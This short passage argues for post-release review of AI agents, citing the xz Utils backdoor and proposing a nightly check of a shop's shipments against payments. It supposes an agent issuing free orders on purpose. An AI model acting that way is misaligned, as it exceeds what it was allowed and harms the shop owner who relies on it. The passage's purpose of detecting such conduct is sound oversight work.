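The review should also continue after release, since the xz Utils backdoor was discovered through a delay in a running system. For the shop, someone could compare the goods shipped each night with the payments received and investigate every difference. That would reveal the free orders whether an agent caused them by mistake or on purpose.
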